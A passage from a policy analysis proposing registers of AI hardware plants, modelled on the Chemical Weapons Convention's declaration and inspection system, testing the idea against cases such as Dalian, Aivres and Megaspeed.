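The operator is whoever appoints the plant manager. At Ostrell's Monterrey plant that is the Mexican partner, and at Dalian it was Intel until March 2025. An exporter can use the legal holder's registration number to look up the holder's directors and accounts in company records.

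The owners field should list owners up to the ultimate parent and keep past owners with their dates, so that officials can check old shipments. A sale higher up the chain, such as a Shenzhen group's purchase of Ostrell Holdings, would have to count as a change. Shares in public companies trade all day, so reporting would need a threshold, such as a new owner passing 25 percent or a new ultimate parent.

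Buyers and sellers would both report a change before it took effect, so that a missing or conflicting report would alert the registrar. If reports were due 30 days before closing, companies might sometimes have to give provisional notice, because a deal can close soon after it is approved. SK hynix closed the first part of the Dalian purchase in the same month that China approved it. Nobody can report a court order or a manager's revolt in advance, so the registrar could only ask for a report within a few days of the event.

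### How the chemical weapons treaty tracks factories

The chemical industry has a working register of this kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It covers ordinary factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink and in making mustard gas.

Scher and colleagues cite the treaty's 97 declared weapons production facilities as a precedent for their register. The treaty's civilian sites are more like chip plants, because they belong to ordinary companies that expect to stay in business.

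A member state must declare a site if any plant there made, processed or consumed more than one tonne of thiodiglycol in any of the past three years, or expects to do so next year. The declaration gives the site's name and exact location, the company responsible for it, and the main activities and production capacity of each such plant. The state sends these declarations every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, reporting the past year's activity and the next year's plans separately. It must declare any additional planned activity at least five days before the activity begins.

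The treaty requires less detail about ownership. It accepts the name of either the owner or the operating company, which would not have been enough at Dalian. BIS itself administers the stricter American regulations that carry out the treaty. Every declared facility has a code number. If a facility is sold, the seller and the buyer must both notify BIS before the sale or within 30 days after it, giving the code number, the date and each other's names. BIS can therefore follow an American chemical plant from one owner to the next, which it cannot do for a chip plant through the Entity List.

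OPCW inspectors check the declarations on site. At plants that handle chemicals like thiodiglycol, they normally give 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to four days. They compare the equipment and records with the declaration and look for signs of undeclared chemicals. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year across roughly 5,000 eligible sites, or about one for every twenty sites. Riskier sites were more likely to be chosen. Companies can protect trade secrets during a visit by covering equipment or limiting access, as long as they find another way to satisfy the inspectors. A similar arrangement would probably work in a chip plant, where inspectors could count machines without seeing the settings that make a process valuable.

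If a member suspects that another is hiding a plant, it can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on that country's territory. No member had done so by the treaty's 25th anniversary in 2022. The threat may have deterred cheating, but governments may also have been reluctant to accuse one another in public. Even without a challenge inspection, OPCW staff were still finding gaps in Syria's declaration a decade after it joined in 2013.

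### Countries that refuse to declare

The chemical treaty penalises countries that stay out. Since 2000, its members have been barred from trading thiodiglycol and similar chemicals with non-members. A plant register could copy this by barring toolmakers from selling to or servicing unregistered sites. Advanced fabs depend on machines from a few companies, mostly in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, so losing access to them would be a real penalty.

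China would be the hardest case. Beijing has already denounced the three American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It would be unlikely to disclose its plants' locations and capacities while the United States uses such information to restrict them. The threat of losing equipment would also have less effect on China, since American controls already deny it the most advanced tools. Cutting off equipment would reduce toolmakers' sales too. Faisal reports that ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

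Taiwan, home to most leading-edge fabs, might be willing to declare its plants but unable to join a treaty, because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as an example of a way round this. Taiwan allows them under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it isn't a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

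If a country refuses, other governments could create the entries themselves. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching industrial development for new fabs, and using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. These methods suit large fabs, and *How to Catch a GPU* argues that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today because the plants are too big and complex. But a server assembly line can fit in an ordinary warehouse, so outsiders would have the most trouble registering server assembly plants, whose ownership is already the most obscure in the supply chain.

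### Five cases replayed

To compare the registers, suppose governments had kept both since 2021. The company register lists every company's registration number, names and ultimate parent, and exporters can search it. The plant register has the fields above for every factory that makes AI chips, memory or servers. The last column adds a chip record like the one in the Chip Security Act, supposing Commerce had chosen to keep it.

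| Case | Company register | Plant register | Chip record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aivres | Yes, when it dropped the Inspur name, about May 2023 | Yes, just before the renaming | Not the renaming, but servers sent abroad and who received them |
| Dalian | Partly, from December 2021: a new owner, but not Intel's continuing role | Yes, before each closing, in December 2021 and March 2025 | No |
| Ohio plant | Yes, once Foxconn named the buyer on 4 August 2025 | No, because it was not yet an AI hardware plant | No |
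| Nexperia in Dongguan | No, because the owner on paper did not change | Partly, as a disputed entry from October 2025 | No |
| Megaspeed | Yes, in March and November 2023, but not who was behind the new parent | Never, because it had no factory | Yes, from the first exported chips |

The plant register clearly does better only at Dalian. BIS could have tied its validated end-user entry for the plant to a site number, so that the sale to SK hynix prompted a review. Instead, Intel's name stayed on the list until 2025. The purchase was already public, so the gain would have come from linking the two records.

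In Aivres's case, either register would have shown the new name, but neither would have stopped NVIDIA's sales to the company, which were legal whatever it was called. The registers would have been more useful to the freight forwarders and data centres that received Aivres's servers. The plant register would also have to cover server factories in the United States, which a register designed around foreign threats might leave out.

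The Lordstown plant in Ohio was a car factory when SoftBank's purchasing company bought it, so a plant register would not have had to include it until the new owner planned to make data centre equipment there. A register of every building that might one day make servers would be enormous. The company register could have identified SoftBank on the day of Foxconn's filing, four days before Bloomberg did, but only if American law required companies like Crescent Dune to name their parent companies.

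Nexperia's simple chips would probably fall outside a register of AI hardware, but a memory or packaging plant could have a similar dispute. If Nexperia's Dongguan plant had been registered in October 2025, the head office in Nijmegen and the managers in Dongguan would presumably have filed contradictory reports about who appointed the plant's management. The registrar could not have settled the dispute, and a Chinese registrar might have sided with Dongguan. Suppliers could still have learned from a disputed entry that the registered owner might not control what happened to their goods.

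### Buyers without factories

A plant register would fail most clearly with Megaspeed, which kept its NVIDIA hardware in other companies' data centres. Its owner could have changed without any plant's entry changing. Adding data centres to the register would help only partly, because a building's entry would name the landlord and, at best, the tenants, but not the tenants' owners.

A chip record would have revealed the company much sooner, and it would work better if governments also kept a register of plants. Suppose a packaging plant can finish 10,000 AI chips a month, but its owner reports only 8,000 new serial numbers. The other 2,000 may be idle capacity or unreported chips. Memory deliveries would help show which. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips use eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory each, so a plant that used 64,000 stacks probably made 8,000 chips, and one that used 80,000 probably made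 10,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists two kinds of check that would support this: records of who held each component along the supply chain, and inspections to confirm a plant's claimed capacity.

Even accurate records would omit some customers. American export rules define the end-user as the person abroad who receives the goods and ultimately uses them. In the Chip Security Act's record, that would most naturally be the company running the servers. If Alibaba is Megaspeed's main customer, as alleged, the record would still list Megaspeed as the end-user.

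NVIDIA now requires neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, which relays a report in The Information. An honest list would show a direct rental to Alibaba, but a reseller between the two would make the user harder to identify. RiCloud AI's list, for instance, would presumably name the Taiwanese whiskey business but might not show who was going to use the servers.
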